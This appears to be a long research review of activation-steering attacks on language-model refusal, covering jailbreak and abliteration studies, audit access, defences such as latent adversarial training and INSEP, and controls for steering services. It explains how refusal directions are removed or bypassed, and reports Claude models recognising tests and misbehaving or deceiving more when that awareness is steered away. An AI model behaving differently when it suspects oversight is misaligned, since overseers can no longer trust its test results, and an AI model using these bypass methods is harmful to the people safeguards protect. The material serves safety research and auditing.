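A model that passes prompt tests may still stop refusing when its hidden states are steered. Llama 3 8B refused 96% of plain requests under the phrase rule, and the version with latent adversarial training refused all of them even with a forced first word. Steering stopped at least 91% of refusals in both. A company that plans to publish a model's weights, or to let customers steer it, therefore can't rely on prompt tests alone, which is one reason to give auditors access to the model's internals.

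A model's failure under steering doesn't show that prompt-only users can get harmful answers from it. Steering succeeded on at least 91% of requests in all seven of Mishra and colleagues' models, while the forced word's success rate ranged from 0% to 99.7%. We can't use a test that nearly every model fails to tell which models resist prompts. Suppose steering breaks 99% of the models that a certain prompt attack breaks, and 95% of the models that resist that attack. Learning that steering broke a particular model then multiplies the odds that the prompt attack works on it by only 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04.

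Steering can still show how much damage a successful prompt might do, because any dangerous knowledge that a steered model reveals might also come out through a prompt that gets past refusal. Testers have to try prompts to find out how likely that is. Mishra and colleagues recommend that benchmarks report success by steering and success by prompting separately instead of combining them in one score for "jailbreakability".

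The separation between steered states and the states that prompts can reach does not hold when the developer has steered the product, because users then reach steered states without needing a special prompt. A theorem about which states prompts can reach in the unsteered model therefore does not protect these developers.

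## How can an audit test activations?

An auditor can test below the prompt level by changing a model's activations or weights and measuring how its behaviour changes. This requires access to the model's internals, which outside auditors of closed models have seldom had. It also requires careful controls, because almost any large enough change to the activations alters what a model writes.

### The case for internal access

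*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that prompt tests can find failures but can't show that a model has none. Even if a model refuses a thousand harmful requests, some other wording may still work, and there are too many wordings to try them all. The worst behaviour that prompt tests find is therefore only a lower bound on the worst that a prompt could cause.

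With internal access, auditors can use gradients to search for damaging prompts, test a model separately from the filters around it, and fine-tune it to see whether it still has an ability that its developer tried to suppress. They can also attack the activations directly. Casper and colleagues expect such attacks to expose some failures that are hard to find through prompts, because a model represents concepts more abstractly in its hidden layers than in its input. They cite several studies in which robustness to attacks on hidden layers accompanied robustness to altered inputs, but those studies concern image models.

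Prompt tests have the advantage of realism. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that prompt-only access is the minimum for an informative audit, and that the results of prompt tests are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. This guarantee holds only if auditors test the same configuration that customers use and the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, and neither condition is certain for current models.

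Developers worry that internal access will leak their weights or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues describe three ways to reduce this risk. A developer can let auditors run their own analyses through an interface without giving them the weights, as NDIF does for researchers. It can also invite them to work on site, as nuclear inspectors do, or bind them by contract and law, as in financial auditing. The interface needs careful design, because some internal measurements would let an outsider reconstruct the weights.

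In early 2024, official frameworks such as the EU's draft AI Act and a since-revoked US executive order relied heavily on audits. Casper and colleagues found that calls for audits often did not specify what access auditors should have. As far as the public knew, the outside audits that developers volunteered for were mainly prompt tests.

### Do tampering attacks predict other failures?

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested part of this argument experimentally by checking whether attacks on a model's activations and weights predict how well prompt attacks will work on it.

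In their main experiment, they used eight unlearning methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama 3 8B and saved eight versions from each training run. They added one model that other researchers had published, for a total of 65. They attacked each model in 11 ways. Five attacks used prompts, and six tampered with the model. Of those six, two added a learned perturbation to the input embeddings or to a hidden layer, one deleted some of the weights, and three fine-tuned the model.

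The measure of success was the model's score on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives about 25%. Each attack had to work across all the questions at once, so it couldn't succeed by forcing one particular answer. The table shows the best version from five of the eight methods.

| Unlearning method | Score after unlearning | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack |
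|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

An auditor who used only prompts would have concluded that representation rerouting had worked almost perfectly, even though most of the knowledge remained in the model. TAR resisted tampering best, but it damaged the model so badly that the model had difficulty producing fluent text.

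The better of two kinds of fine-tuning attack did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The researchers then compared fine-tuning with a prompt attack they hadn't designed their experiment around, a private one from the UK AI Security Institute that most of the team couldn't see. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. Fine-tuning can therefore provide a cautious estimate of what an unknown prompt attack might recover, but not a guaranteed upper limit.

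The results for activations are weaker. A model's vulnerability to the hidden-layer perturbation correlated with its vulnerability to the five ordinary prompt attacks. But only deleting weights and fine-tuning on harmless text gave results that correlated clearly with vulnerability to the institute's private attack. Adding tampering results to prompt results improved predictions of the worst prompt attack modestly, raising the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83 with four predictors, and didn't consistently improve predictions of the average one.

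The sixty-five models also provide less evidence than sixty-five independent models would, since they all descend from one original and most are snapshots of the same eight training runs. Che and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

The evidence for refusal is weaker still. The researchers repeated the experiment on nine versions of Llama 3 8B that other developers had trained, eight to refuse and one to comply with everything. Fine-tuning beat the best of the five prompt attacks on all eight refusing models, but tampering success did not clearly correlate with the success of those prompt attacks. Tampering success did correlate with the success of Cascade, a commercial multi-turn attack. But Cascade was often stronger, so tampering didn't give even a cautious estimate of how well Cascade would do.

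In these experiments, tampering took less compute than GCG, the gradient-guided prompt search. GCG ran the model at least 5,120 times to build an attack, while the hidden-layer attack ran it 600 times and computed 600 gradients. Fine-tuning was listed as needing 16 or fewer of each. According to Che and colleagues, Meta did not mention tampering attacks in its published accounts of safety testing for Llama 2 and Llama 3, although it was about to release the weights publicly.

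### Random pushes at every layer

*Probing the Safety Robustness of LLMs in Latent Space* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test designed specifically for activations. Without needing to know any refusal direction, the auditor pushes the model's activations in a random direction at one layer, judges the reply, and repeats this for every layer.

The push starts as a list of random numbers δ. Gu and colleagues rescale it to match the activation h at that layer:

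δ′ = μ(h) + σ(h) × (δ − μ(δ)) / σ(δ)

Here μ is the average of a list's entries and σ is their standard deviation. The steered activation is h + δ′. Rescaling keeps the text readable in the Llama models, where unscaled steering produced gibberish.

The perturbation δ′ is as long as the activation h itself, although Gu and colleagues describe these perturbations as minor. The squared length of any list of d numbers is d(μ² + σ²), where μ is the average and σ is the standard deviation, and δ′ has the same average and standard deviation as h. The perturbation is therefore somewhat stronger than the one in Korznikov and colleagues' revised tests. A random perturbation of this size leaves the activation with a cosine similarity of only about 0.7 to the original.

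The researchers sent 100 harmful requests from AdvBench to 12 open-weight models. For each model, they report the success rate at the worst single layer and the share of requests for which the attack worked at at least one layer. The table leaves out three base models and two of the smaller reasoning models.

| Model | No steering | Worst single layer | At least one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 12% | 47% | 94% |
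| Qwen2.5-7B | 11% | 43% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 18% | 42% | 92% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6% | 23% | 52% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11% | 33% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 42% | 55% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 7% | 43% | 93% |

Under steering, the base version of Llama 3.1-8B scored 66% at its worst layer and 98% when any layer counted. Without steering, the safety-trained version scored 18% and the base version 49%. The two versions were much closer under steering, which Gu and colleagues take as a sign that ordinary tests overstate how robust safety training is.

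The last two rows are among the few steering results for reasoning models. They should be read with caution because Gu and colleagues varied reply length only between 20 and 100 tokens, and even 100 tokens is usually too few for such a model to finish its reasoning. Within that range, longer replies were more often harmful.

### Why "at least one layer" is always higher

Much of the rise from 18% to 92% in Llama 3.1-8B comes from how the measure works. It counts a request as broken if an attack succeeds at "at least one layer", so the rate can't be lower than the worst layer's and is usually much higher. If attacks at each of 32 layers succeeded on three requests out of 100, and no two layers shared any of those requests, the worst layer would score 3% and the combined measure 96%.

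Failures in the real data overlapped more than that. Gu and colleagues found that a request that failed at one layer tended to fail at many others. Still, 50 of the 100 requests tested on Llama 3.1-8B did not fail at the worst layer but did fail at another.

Testing each layer also means making another attempt at the same request. Trying 32 different random vectors at a single layer, or sampling 32 replies from the unsteered model, might produce some of the same increase. Gu and colleagues don't report either comparison, so we can't tell from the 92% how much the choice of layer matters.

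Judging errors build up in the same way. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 5% of safe replies as harmful, independently each time. A request that the model always answers safely then has a 1 − 0.95³², or 81%, chance of counting as broken after 32 layers. The judge in this study, QwQ-32B, matched human labels on only 79 of 100 replies. That was the best result among the three judges the researchers compared, and GPT-4 matched on 62. They don't report how many of QwQ-32B's errors were false alarms, but its 18% rate of harmful replies for Llama 3.1-8B without steering is suspiciously high. Korznikov and colleagues got no harmful replies from the same unsteered model on a different set of 100 requests.

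The rate an auditor should use depends on the threat. Someone with full control of a model can try every layer and keep whatever works, so the combined rate across layers is relevant for open weights. A developer that steers a product at one layer needs the rate for that layer.

The worst-layer rate also varies with the random seed. In Llama 3.1-8B, it was 42%, 56% and 65% across three seeds. Gu and colleagues respond by fixing the seed for all their other experiments, which makes the results repeatable but not representative. An auditor would do better to run many seeds and report the average and the spread.

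### The probability of the original refusal

Gu and colleagues also propose a signal that requires no judge. They take the model's original safe response y to a request x and measure how unlikely it has become under steering:

L(x, y) = −Σ log P(yₜ | x, earlier tokens of y)

This is the negative log-likelihood, which is zero if the model is certain to write exactly y and grows as y becomes less likely. For example, if a refusal has four tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, its negative log-likelihood is 0.42. If steering lowers the probability of the first token to 0.1 and leaves the others unchanged, the figure rises to 2.62.

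Random steering raised this figure in all four models for which the researchers plot it. The rise means only that the model has become less likely to write those particular words, which would also happen if it worded its refusal differently or produced gibberish. It therefore doesn't establish the researchers' interpretation that the model's confidence in its refusal has collapsed. The measurement takes little compute and gives the same result every time, so it could help an auditor decide which layers and directions to examine more closely, but the auditor would still have to read the replies.

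An audit that uses only random directions will underestimate what a deliberate attacker could do, because directions computed from gradients can be more damaging. With a direction computed from gradients, the worst-layer rate rose from 41% to 82% in Llama 3.1-8B and from 45% to 74% in Qwen2.5-7B.

The study's evidence that steering strengthens prompt attacks is weaker than it looks. In Llama 3.1-8B, GCG succeeded on 14% of requests alone and 93% when combined with steering, but steering alone succeeded on 92%. In four of the six models tested this way, the combination succeeded less often than steering alone did in the main results.

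### Training against the pushes

The researchers collected 4,862 successful attacks and used 60% of them to train the models with a method they call Layer-wise Adversarial Patch Training. During training, they shifted the model's activations at a layer where an attack had worked and rewarded the model for still giving its original safe response. They then averaged the trained weights with the original ones, giving the trained weights the largest share, up to half, that lowered the score on a common-sense test by no more than five points.

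On the attacks held back for testing, the worst-layer rate fell from 60% to 28% in Llama 3.2-3B, from 36% to 13% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 35% to 30% in Llama 3.1-8B. Llama 3.1-8B may have improved so little because its trained weights made up only 10% of the average, compared with 50% in the other two. Layers that the training hadn't targeted also improved. Scores on arithmetic problems fell by one to four points in these three models.

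After training, the weakest layer changed in all six models, including the base versions. In Qwen2.5-7B it moved from layer 14 to layer 19. Gu and colleagues conclude that weakness isn't tied to a fixed place in the network, and warn that training could keep moving it from one layer to another. They had previously recommended targeted training at specific "fragile layers" in an earlier version of the paper, *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025).

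The new view is probably right, but the change in the weakest layer's location is poor evidence for it. In a separate measurement on other requests, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B was already weakest at layer 19. The weakest layer also differed between the two measurements in two of the other three untrained models that appear in both. When many layers have similar rates, small changes in the data can change which layer has the highest rate. Either way, an auditor shouldn't test only the layer that was weakest last time.

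### Eight models, two steering methods

Gu and colleagues used directions with no meaning. In *Breaking Bad*, Agarwal, Kaur and colleagues (2026) instead audited eight open-weight models with directions chosen to cause jailbreaks. They presented the work at a NeurIPS workshop in 2025.

The researchers compared two ways of finding and applying a direction. Universal Steering trains a predictor on labelled prompts, derives a direction from the predictor's gradients, and steers every layer. Representation Engineering, the method of Zou and colleagues, finds the main direction along which paired prompts differ and steers only the layers where it matters most. For each model and method, they chose a steering strength using ten requests and then tested it on 100 others. The table shows the share of replies that complied.

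| Model | Universal Steering | Representation Engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 86% | 57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (compressed to 4 bits) | 91% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2% | 59% |
| Qwen3-32B | 57% | 82% |
| Phi-4 3.8B | 1% | 67% |
| Phi-4 14B | 55% | 0% |

Agarwal and colleagues emphasise the differences between model families, with the Llama models highly vulnerable and GPT-OSS-120B robust. But results varied just as much between methods. An auditor using only Universal Steering would have ranked the small Phi-4 model among the safest of the eight. An auditor using only Representation Engineering would have found that same model easy to break and the larger Phi-4 model impossible to break, so a low success rate may mean only that the auditor chose the wrong method.

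As the steering strength increased, GPT-OSS-120B went from mostly refusing to mostly producing gibberish, and the search found no usable strength in between. The resulting zeros are a good sign, but they don't prove the model is robust, because the search tried only two methods. The choice of vector can make a large difference. On GPT-OSS-20B, Xiong and colleagues' compliance vector got harmful answers to only 6% of plain requests, compared with 94% here.

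The scoring also has no independent check. Grok-4 helped write the test requests and judged all the replies. The researchers tried GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judges, but both refused. The main results don't include random vectors for comparison either, so some of the compliance might have come from steering the model strongly in any direction.

### A checklist for a causal test

These studies, together with those in earlier sections, suggest what an auditor should do before concluding that a particular steering vector weakens refusal.

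1. Run the same requests without steering. If the software picks tokens at random, give the unsteered model as many attempts as the steered one.
2. Repeat the test with random vectors of the same length, at the same layers and tokens. If the chosen vector is no different from a random one, the chance that it does more damage than all of 19 random vectors is 1 in 20.
3. Reverse the vector. If refusal depends on the direction, the reversed vector should strengthen it or at least do less damage. If both versions do equal damage, the size of the push is the more likely cause.
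4. Try a range of strengths, from one with no visible effect to one that makes the text incoherent, and report them all. A test at a single strength can miss the problem entirely, as Cao and colleagues' results showed.
5. Project the suspected component, such as the refusal direction, out of the vector and test again. Project out a random direction as well, for comparison.
6. Test ordinary abilities at the same strength. Harmful answers from a model that can no longer do arithmetic are unlikely to help anyone.
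7. Have people check a sample of the judge's labels, including labels for replies under random vectors. In the RWKV tests described in the first section, the judge exaggerated the success of exactly those replies.

Suppose an auditor follows this list to test a JSON vector and gets the following results, which are invented for illustration. The model answers 2% of harmful requests without steering and 20% with the vector. With nineteen random vectors, it answers 6% on average and 11% with the worst one. The reversed vector gives 5%, and projecting out the refusal direction lowers the JSON vector's rate from 20% to 17%.

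The auditor can conclude that the JSON direction itself matters, since no random vector caused as large an increase and the reversed vector caused no more than a typical random one. Adding any vector of that length would probably have produced about four points of the increase, which the auditor would have attributed to the JSON direction without the random vectors for comparison. Overlap with the refusal direction seems to account for only about three points, so projecting out the refusal direction would be a poor fix.

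This kind of test shows why a vector is dangerous. To decide whether a product is safe to release, the auditor should test the exact configuration customers will use, as argued in the second section. This can be difficult if the steering switches on only for some requests.

Anthropic planned a system of this kind. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that the company announced in the system card (the safety report it publishes with a model) that Claude Fable 5 would limit its help with developing frontier AI models. The methods included steering vectors and rewritten prompts, and Anthropic would not have told users. It withdrew the plan within 48 hours after strong criticism. An outside auditor whose requests never triggered the steering would have tested a different model from the one some customers got. The auditor would have needed to know what triggered the steering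 and to test both requests that triggered it and requests that didn't.

### Steering models that suspect a test

Developers also steer their own models before release to find out whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. Anthropic has published the most about this. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, either told testers it suspected a test or refused to go on in about 13% of cases, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. Anthropic's researchers found features that were active when a scenario seemed fake or suspicious, and suppressed them by steering. The model then voiced suspicion much less often and, in some tests, misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so its awareness of being tested explained only part of its improvement.

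Suppressing Claude Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested made it somewhat more willing to cooperate with misuse and with harmful instructions from a developer, but had little effect on its other behaviour. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes two possible explanations from Anthropic. The first is that the model may be less safe in real use than in tests. The second is that its suspicion may be part of how it recognises misuse. In that case, it would be just as suspicious of a real criminal, and the steering removed a safeguard that works in practice.

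Anthropic included a similar experiment in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. According to Hugo Bowne-Anderson's summary, *Evaluation Awareness*, steering again made the model cooperate more with misuse but had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. But in Claude Opus 4.7, the steering increased deception more than it had in earlier models.

The increase in cooperation with misuse has a third possible explanation. Steering with random vectors or harmless features also makes models answer more harmful requests, so steering against test awareness might do the same even if awareness played no role. Random vectors of equal length are the right comparison here too, and only an effect larger than theirs would be evidence about awareness. To distinguish between Anthropic's two explanations, researchers could steer the model on harmful requests that it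 treats as real. If its refusals weakened there as well, the vector would be removing something that refusals depend on outside tests.

Steering may also hide a model's awareness of being tested without removing it. In Opus 4.6, steering reduced how often the model mentioned a test but had much less effect on its unspoken awareness. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, though with only modest effects on behaviour so far. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. An auditor who steers such a model until it stops mentioning tests should therefore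 also check its activations for signs that it still recognises them.

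## Which defences work, and against whom?

A company that runs a model on its own servers can do a lot to defend against steering attacks. It can clean the steering vectors it uses, retest the steered model and filter the model's replies. Developers can also train a model so that refusal is harder to remove, which matters most when they publish the weights. None of the defences tested so far reliably stops a skilled person who has a copy of the weights.

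### Cleaning a vector

The simplest defence is to project the refusal direction r out of a steering vector before using it. In the results reported earlier, this removed 82% of the extra harmful compliance caused by poisoned vectors, but only 11% to 25% of the effect of ordinary behaviour vectors on refusal.

Aidakhmetov and colleagues searched for rewordings and kept only those that turned the vector further against r. Most of the harm they added therefore lay along the direction that projection removes. Li and colleagues instead built their vectors from questions about traits such as sycophancy. Nothing in that process concentrated the effect on refusal along r, so projection left most of it in place.

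A cleverer supplier might pass an overlap check by searching directly for vectors that produce harmful answers while staying at right angles to r. The attacker that Aidakhmetov and colleagues simulated instead searched for overlap with r and stopped at the permitted limit. In Korznikov and colleagues' tests, the worst sparse autoencoder feature made the model answer 35 of 100 harmful requests despite having almost no overlap with r. It is unclear whether an attacker could produce such a vector from innocent-looking example texts.

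Projection should therefore stop a supplier who aims at the standard refusal direction, but perhaps not one who deliberately avoids it.

### Building a safer vector

A developer can also change the examples used to build a vector. Xiong and colleagues did this with STEER-BIND, a method described in an appendix. Their original compliance vector contrasted compliant replies with refusals, using only harmless instructions. For STEER-BIND, they paired 50 harmless instructions with compliant replies and 50 harmful requests with refusals. The resulting vector should push the model to answer harmless instructions and refuse harmful requests.

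| Llama 3 8B | No steering | Compliance vector | STEER-BIND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals of harmless requests | 2% | 0% | 1% |
| Harmful answers, plain requests | 4% | 36% | 5% |
| Harmful answers, CoP prompt attack | 73% | 93% | 76% |

(The figures differ slightly from those in the paper's main experiments.)

STEER-BIND removed nearly all of the damage. However, Llama 3 was a poor choice for this test because it refused only two of 100 harmless requests without steering. STEER-BIND reduced that to one, which could easily be chance, and a vector that did nothing would have produced almost the same table. Gemma 7B would have been more informative because it refused far more harmless requests without steering.

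Goyal and Daumé's results are another reason for caution, because their models became more vulnerable to jailbreak prompts despite a similar safeguard. Safety-aware examples may protect better against plain harmful questions than against jailbreak prompts.

### Training under attack

Latent adversarial training changes the model instead of the vector. The developer trains the model to refuse while an attacker disturbs its activations. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, describe this as a contest between two players. Let h be the activations on a harmful request and let L(h, y) measure how unlikely the model is to write reply y. The attacker chooses a disturbance δ, no longer than a limit ε, to make a harmful answer likely:

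minimise L(h + δ, harmful answer) over δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The developer then adjusts the weights θ to make a refusal likely despite that disturbance:

minimise L(h + δ, refusal) over θ

The two steps alternate throughout training. Sheshadri and colleagues' attacker tries to elicit a specific harmful answer. In an earlier, untargeted version, which Casper and other researchers used against hidden backdoors, the attacker only tried to make the desired reply less likely. In Sheshadri and colleagues' comparison, the untargeted version protected about as well as the targeted one against some attacks and much worse against others.

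The toy model from the first section shows why the limit ε matters. It refuses when an activation's refusal score is above 4, and a typical harmful request scores 5.6. If ε is 2, the attacker can lower that score to 3.6. The model could learn to refuse at 3.6, either by lowering its threshold, at the risk of refusing more harmless requests, or by using other information in the activation. But someone who steers the finished model can exceed that limit. A push of 5 lowers the score to 0.6, which is below the harmless average of 1.4, so no threshold on this score would help.

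Sheshadri and colleagues applied the method to Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, perturbing four layers at once. They also perturbed the input embeddings in a similar way and combined this with ordinary refusal training. These are the attack success rates for Llama 3.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training only | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR (automated rewriting) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
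| Forced opening | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG suffix | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |

The score on MMLU, a broad exam, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. Training took about nine times as much computation as refusal training alone, but over 700 times less than R2D2, which runs GCG attacks throughout training. The true attack success rates may be lower than the table shows, because the researchers estimate that in some cases most of the answers their judge marked as harmful were false alarms. They still found jailbreaks by hand. For Llama 3, the table doesn't let us separate the effect of disturbing hidden layers from that of disturbing the embeddings.

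All of these attacks use text. The training disturbed activations only while the model read the request, whereas most steering attacks continue through the reply, so good results against prompts may not carry over to steering. In Mishra and colleagues' test, a model with this training completely resisted a forced first word, but under steering, 91% of its replies contained no refusal phrase.

### Practising without the refusal direction

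Other developers train against one particular disturbance, the removal of the refusal direction. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) call their version ReFAT (*Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*). They first examined four kinds of prompt attack on three models and found that each moved activations against the refusal direction. When they reset the refusal component to its usual value for harmful requests, the attacks mostly stopped working. If prompt attacks share this mechanism, a developer can prepare a model for many of them by simulating it directly, which takes much less computation than searching for adversarial prompts.

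During training, ReFAT replaces the refusal component of each harmful request's activation with the harmless average:

h′ = h − (r·h)r + m r

Here m is the average of r·h over harmless requests. The model must then learn to refuse without its clearest sign that the request is harmful. ReFAT recomputes r throughout training from random samples of requests. According to Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, this training cut the success rate of removing the direction from 53% to 10% on Llama 3 8B. ("Abliteration" is the popular name for editing the weights to remove the refusal direction.)

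*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025), one of several later variations on this idea, randomly removes the refusal direction during training so that the model learns to rebuild refusal when it is missing. Removing it too rarely teaches the model too little, and removing it too often makes the model refuse many harmless requests. According to Young, the method cuts attack success by about 95%.

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) responds to the evidence that refusal has more than one direction. Its method finds a refusal mechanism, disables it, and trains the model until it refuses in a new way. It then repeats the process with every mechanism found so far disabled. In principle, an attacker would have to find all of these mechanisms to stop the model from refusing.

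Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, show why protection against one kind of tampering is not enough. They tested two defences against harmful fine-tuning. TAR, which Che and colleagues also tested, simulates fine-tuning attacks during training. SEAM tries to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's other abilities. Neither prepares the model for an attacker who removes the refusal direction instead of fine-tuning.

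On BeaverTails, a set of harmful requests, removing the direction raised the attack success rate on ordinary Llama 3.1-8B from 13% to 85%. The rate rose from 2% to 73% with SEAM, and from 5% to 26% with TAR. These figures count a request as broken if any of 96 edits worked on it. A single edit chosen on a separate set of requests reached 58% against SEAM and 6% against TAR. TAR gave real protection on this test, but its results elsewhere are hard to interpret because two tables in the paper give 33% and 77% for what should be the same attack on HarmBench.

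Kuo and colleagues propose their own training method, ART, which simulates removing the direction and can be added to other defences. It lowered the success rates of direction removal, forced openings and the two combined by 10 to 20%.

### Longer refusals and circuit breakers

A short refusal depends heavily on its opening words. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) trains models to write longer refusals, which spreads the refusal signal across more tokens. Young reports that removing the refusal direction lowered the trained models' refusal rates by at most 10%, compared with 70% to 80% for ordinary models. The trained models may still be vulnerable to other jailbreaks, and their longer refusals could annoy users.

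With circuit breakers, also called representation rerouting, the developer trains the model so that its activations move away from their usual course when it starts to produce harmful text. In principle, this could work even after an attacker has got past the refusal, because the model can no longer put together a useful answer. But Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, cite an attack that removes several refusal directions at once and defeats circuit breakers that withstand the removal of one.

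### Testing the defences side by side

Most of the success rates above come from the inventors of each defence, who tested it against a few attacks on a few models. Brugere and colleagues, a team at J.P. Morgan, ran a much larger comparison in November 2026. They trained seven defences on each of eight open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and tested them against five attacks. Four edited the weights to remove refusal, and the fifth forced the opening words of the reply. For three of the weight edits, the attacker could choose the layer that worked best against the defended model.

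One of the seven defences is their own, INSEP. It trains the model so that activations on harmful and harmless requests overlap along the refusal direction. It measures their separation as

d = (harmful average − harmless average)² / (harmful variance + harmless variance)

where the averages and variances describe r·h, the refusal score. In the toy model, the averages are 6.4 and 1.4. If both variances were 1, the separation would be 25/2 = 12.5. If training moved the averages to 4.0 and 3.8, it would fall to 0.02, and the difference between averages would tell an attacker very little. INSEP also trains the model to keep its original refusals and its original answers to harmless requests, so the information that drives refusal has to move somewhere else in the activations.

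The middle columns of the table show average harm scores on Qwen2.5-7B, from 0 (safe) to 1. The last column is an overall score for all eight models, where higher is better. It multiplies safety under the five attacks by the share of the MMLU score that the model keeps, and by the lowest of its scores for coherence, answering the question and accepting harmless requests. The table leaves out Booster, a defence designed for harmful fine-tuning.

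| Defence | Refusal direction removed | Automated search for the best edit | Forced opening | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| ReFAT | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| ART | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| AMRA (false refusal signals) | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.38 (seven models) |
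| INSEP | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.80 |

Latent adversarial training blocked the forced opening completely but gave no protection against the automated search. Mishra and colleagues found the same pattern with a different attack and a different model. ReFAT did worse than no defence on five of the eight models, whereas Young's summary reports a fall from 53% to 10%.

A low harm score can also mean that the defence has broken the model. On harm alone, Qwen with AMRA and Llama 3.2-1B with latent adversarial training would both rank near the top. But only about half of Qwen's replies answered the question, and Llama, which gave almost no harmful answers, refused 86% of harmless requests in tests of needless refusal.

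The comparison is probably biased towards INSEP. Its inventors designed both the overall score and the attack suite, and INSEP includes training against forced openings, which its rivals lacked. The rivals also ran at their published default settings. On Qwen, circuit breakers scored almost the same as no defence, so the default training may have barely changed the model. When the researchers searched over 100 settings, circuit breakers rose from 0.46 to 0.76 on Qwen, still below INSEP's 0.86 at default settings. INSEP's lead is therefore probably real, but smaller than the table shows.

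Most of the attacks also used a refusal direction estimated from requests that overlapped with INSEP's training data. Brugere and colleagues didn't test an attacker who fine-tunes the defended model, or one who uses gradients to find new refusal directions in it, as Wollschläger and colleagues did in undefended models. They describe INSEP as making attacks take more effort, and don't claim that it prevents them.

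None of the five attacks adds a steering vector, so these results don't show whether INSEP or competing defences would protect a developer whose steering vector for JSON output accidentally weakens refusal. Gu and colleagues tested something closer to that case by training models against random pushes to their activations. This reduced successful attacks in most of their tests, although a different layer became the most vulnerable.

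### What a steering service can control

An operator that keeps the model's weights private can restrict what customers do with them. The safest arrangement is a fixed catalogue of vectors, each with a maximum strength, to which customers can't add their own. The operator can then test every vector in the catalogue. Testing 1,000 vectors at three strengths on 100 harmful requests takes 300,000 replies, which an automated judge can handle. If customers may combine any two vectors, there are 499,500 pairs, and testing each pair at only one strength takes about 50 million replies. An operator that can't run that many tests should allow only one vector at a time.

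Limiting steering strength should also help, since Korznikov and colleagues found that harmful compliance rose with strength until the text became incoherent. The limit should apply to the size of the scaled vector relative to the model's usual activations, because a long vector with a small coefficient can change the activations as much as a short vector with a large one.

Rate limits are less useful on their own. If each random vector has an independent 4.6% chance of getting an answer to a given harmful request, the average that Korznikov and colleagues measured for Llama 3.1-8B, an attacker would need about 22 attempts on average. At Neuronpedia's limit of 240 requests an hour, that takes five to six minutes. Monitoring is more useful against this attacker, because someone who repeats the same harmful request with different vectors is easy to notice. The operator can then close the account,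 which a developer that has published its weights can't do.

Xiong and colleagues recommend that developers treat a steering vector like a software patch and repeat their safety tests whenever the vector, layer or strength changes. They suggest testing truthfulness, bias and privacy as well as refusal. Steering settings often sit in a file outside the weights, so an operator could enforce this rule by allowing the server to load only settings that have passed the tests. The operator would also have to disable any option that lets a single request override those settings.

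### A filter outside the model

These tests can't cover every request, so a service also needs a classifier that reads each reply before the user sees it. The classifier should be a separate model, because the vector that weakened the steered model's refusal may also weaken its judgement of its own replies. A separate classifier reads only the text, so the vector doesn't alter its activations.

Steering can help build such a classifier. Safety-trained models rarely produce bad answers on their own, so developers lack examples to train on. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) steered models towards toxicity, sycophancy, hallucination and unfaithfulness to a source text, then trained classifiers on the output. For three of the four behaviours, classifiers trained on the best steered examples performed better than those trained on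 examples from adversarial prompts.

Only 41 of 136 steering configurations beat prompting, because stronger steering made the examples less varied and less coherent. The study didn't test the classifiers on a service running a steered model or on answers to dangerous requests, so it suggests how to get training data but doesn't show how many harmful replies a filter would stop.

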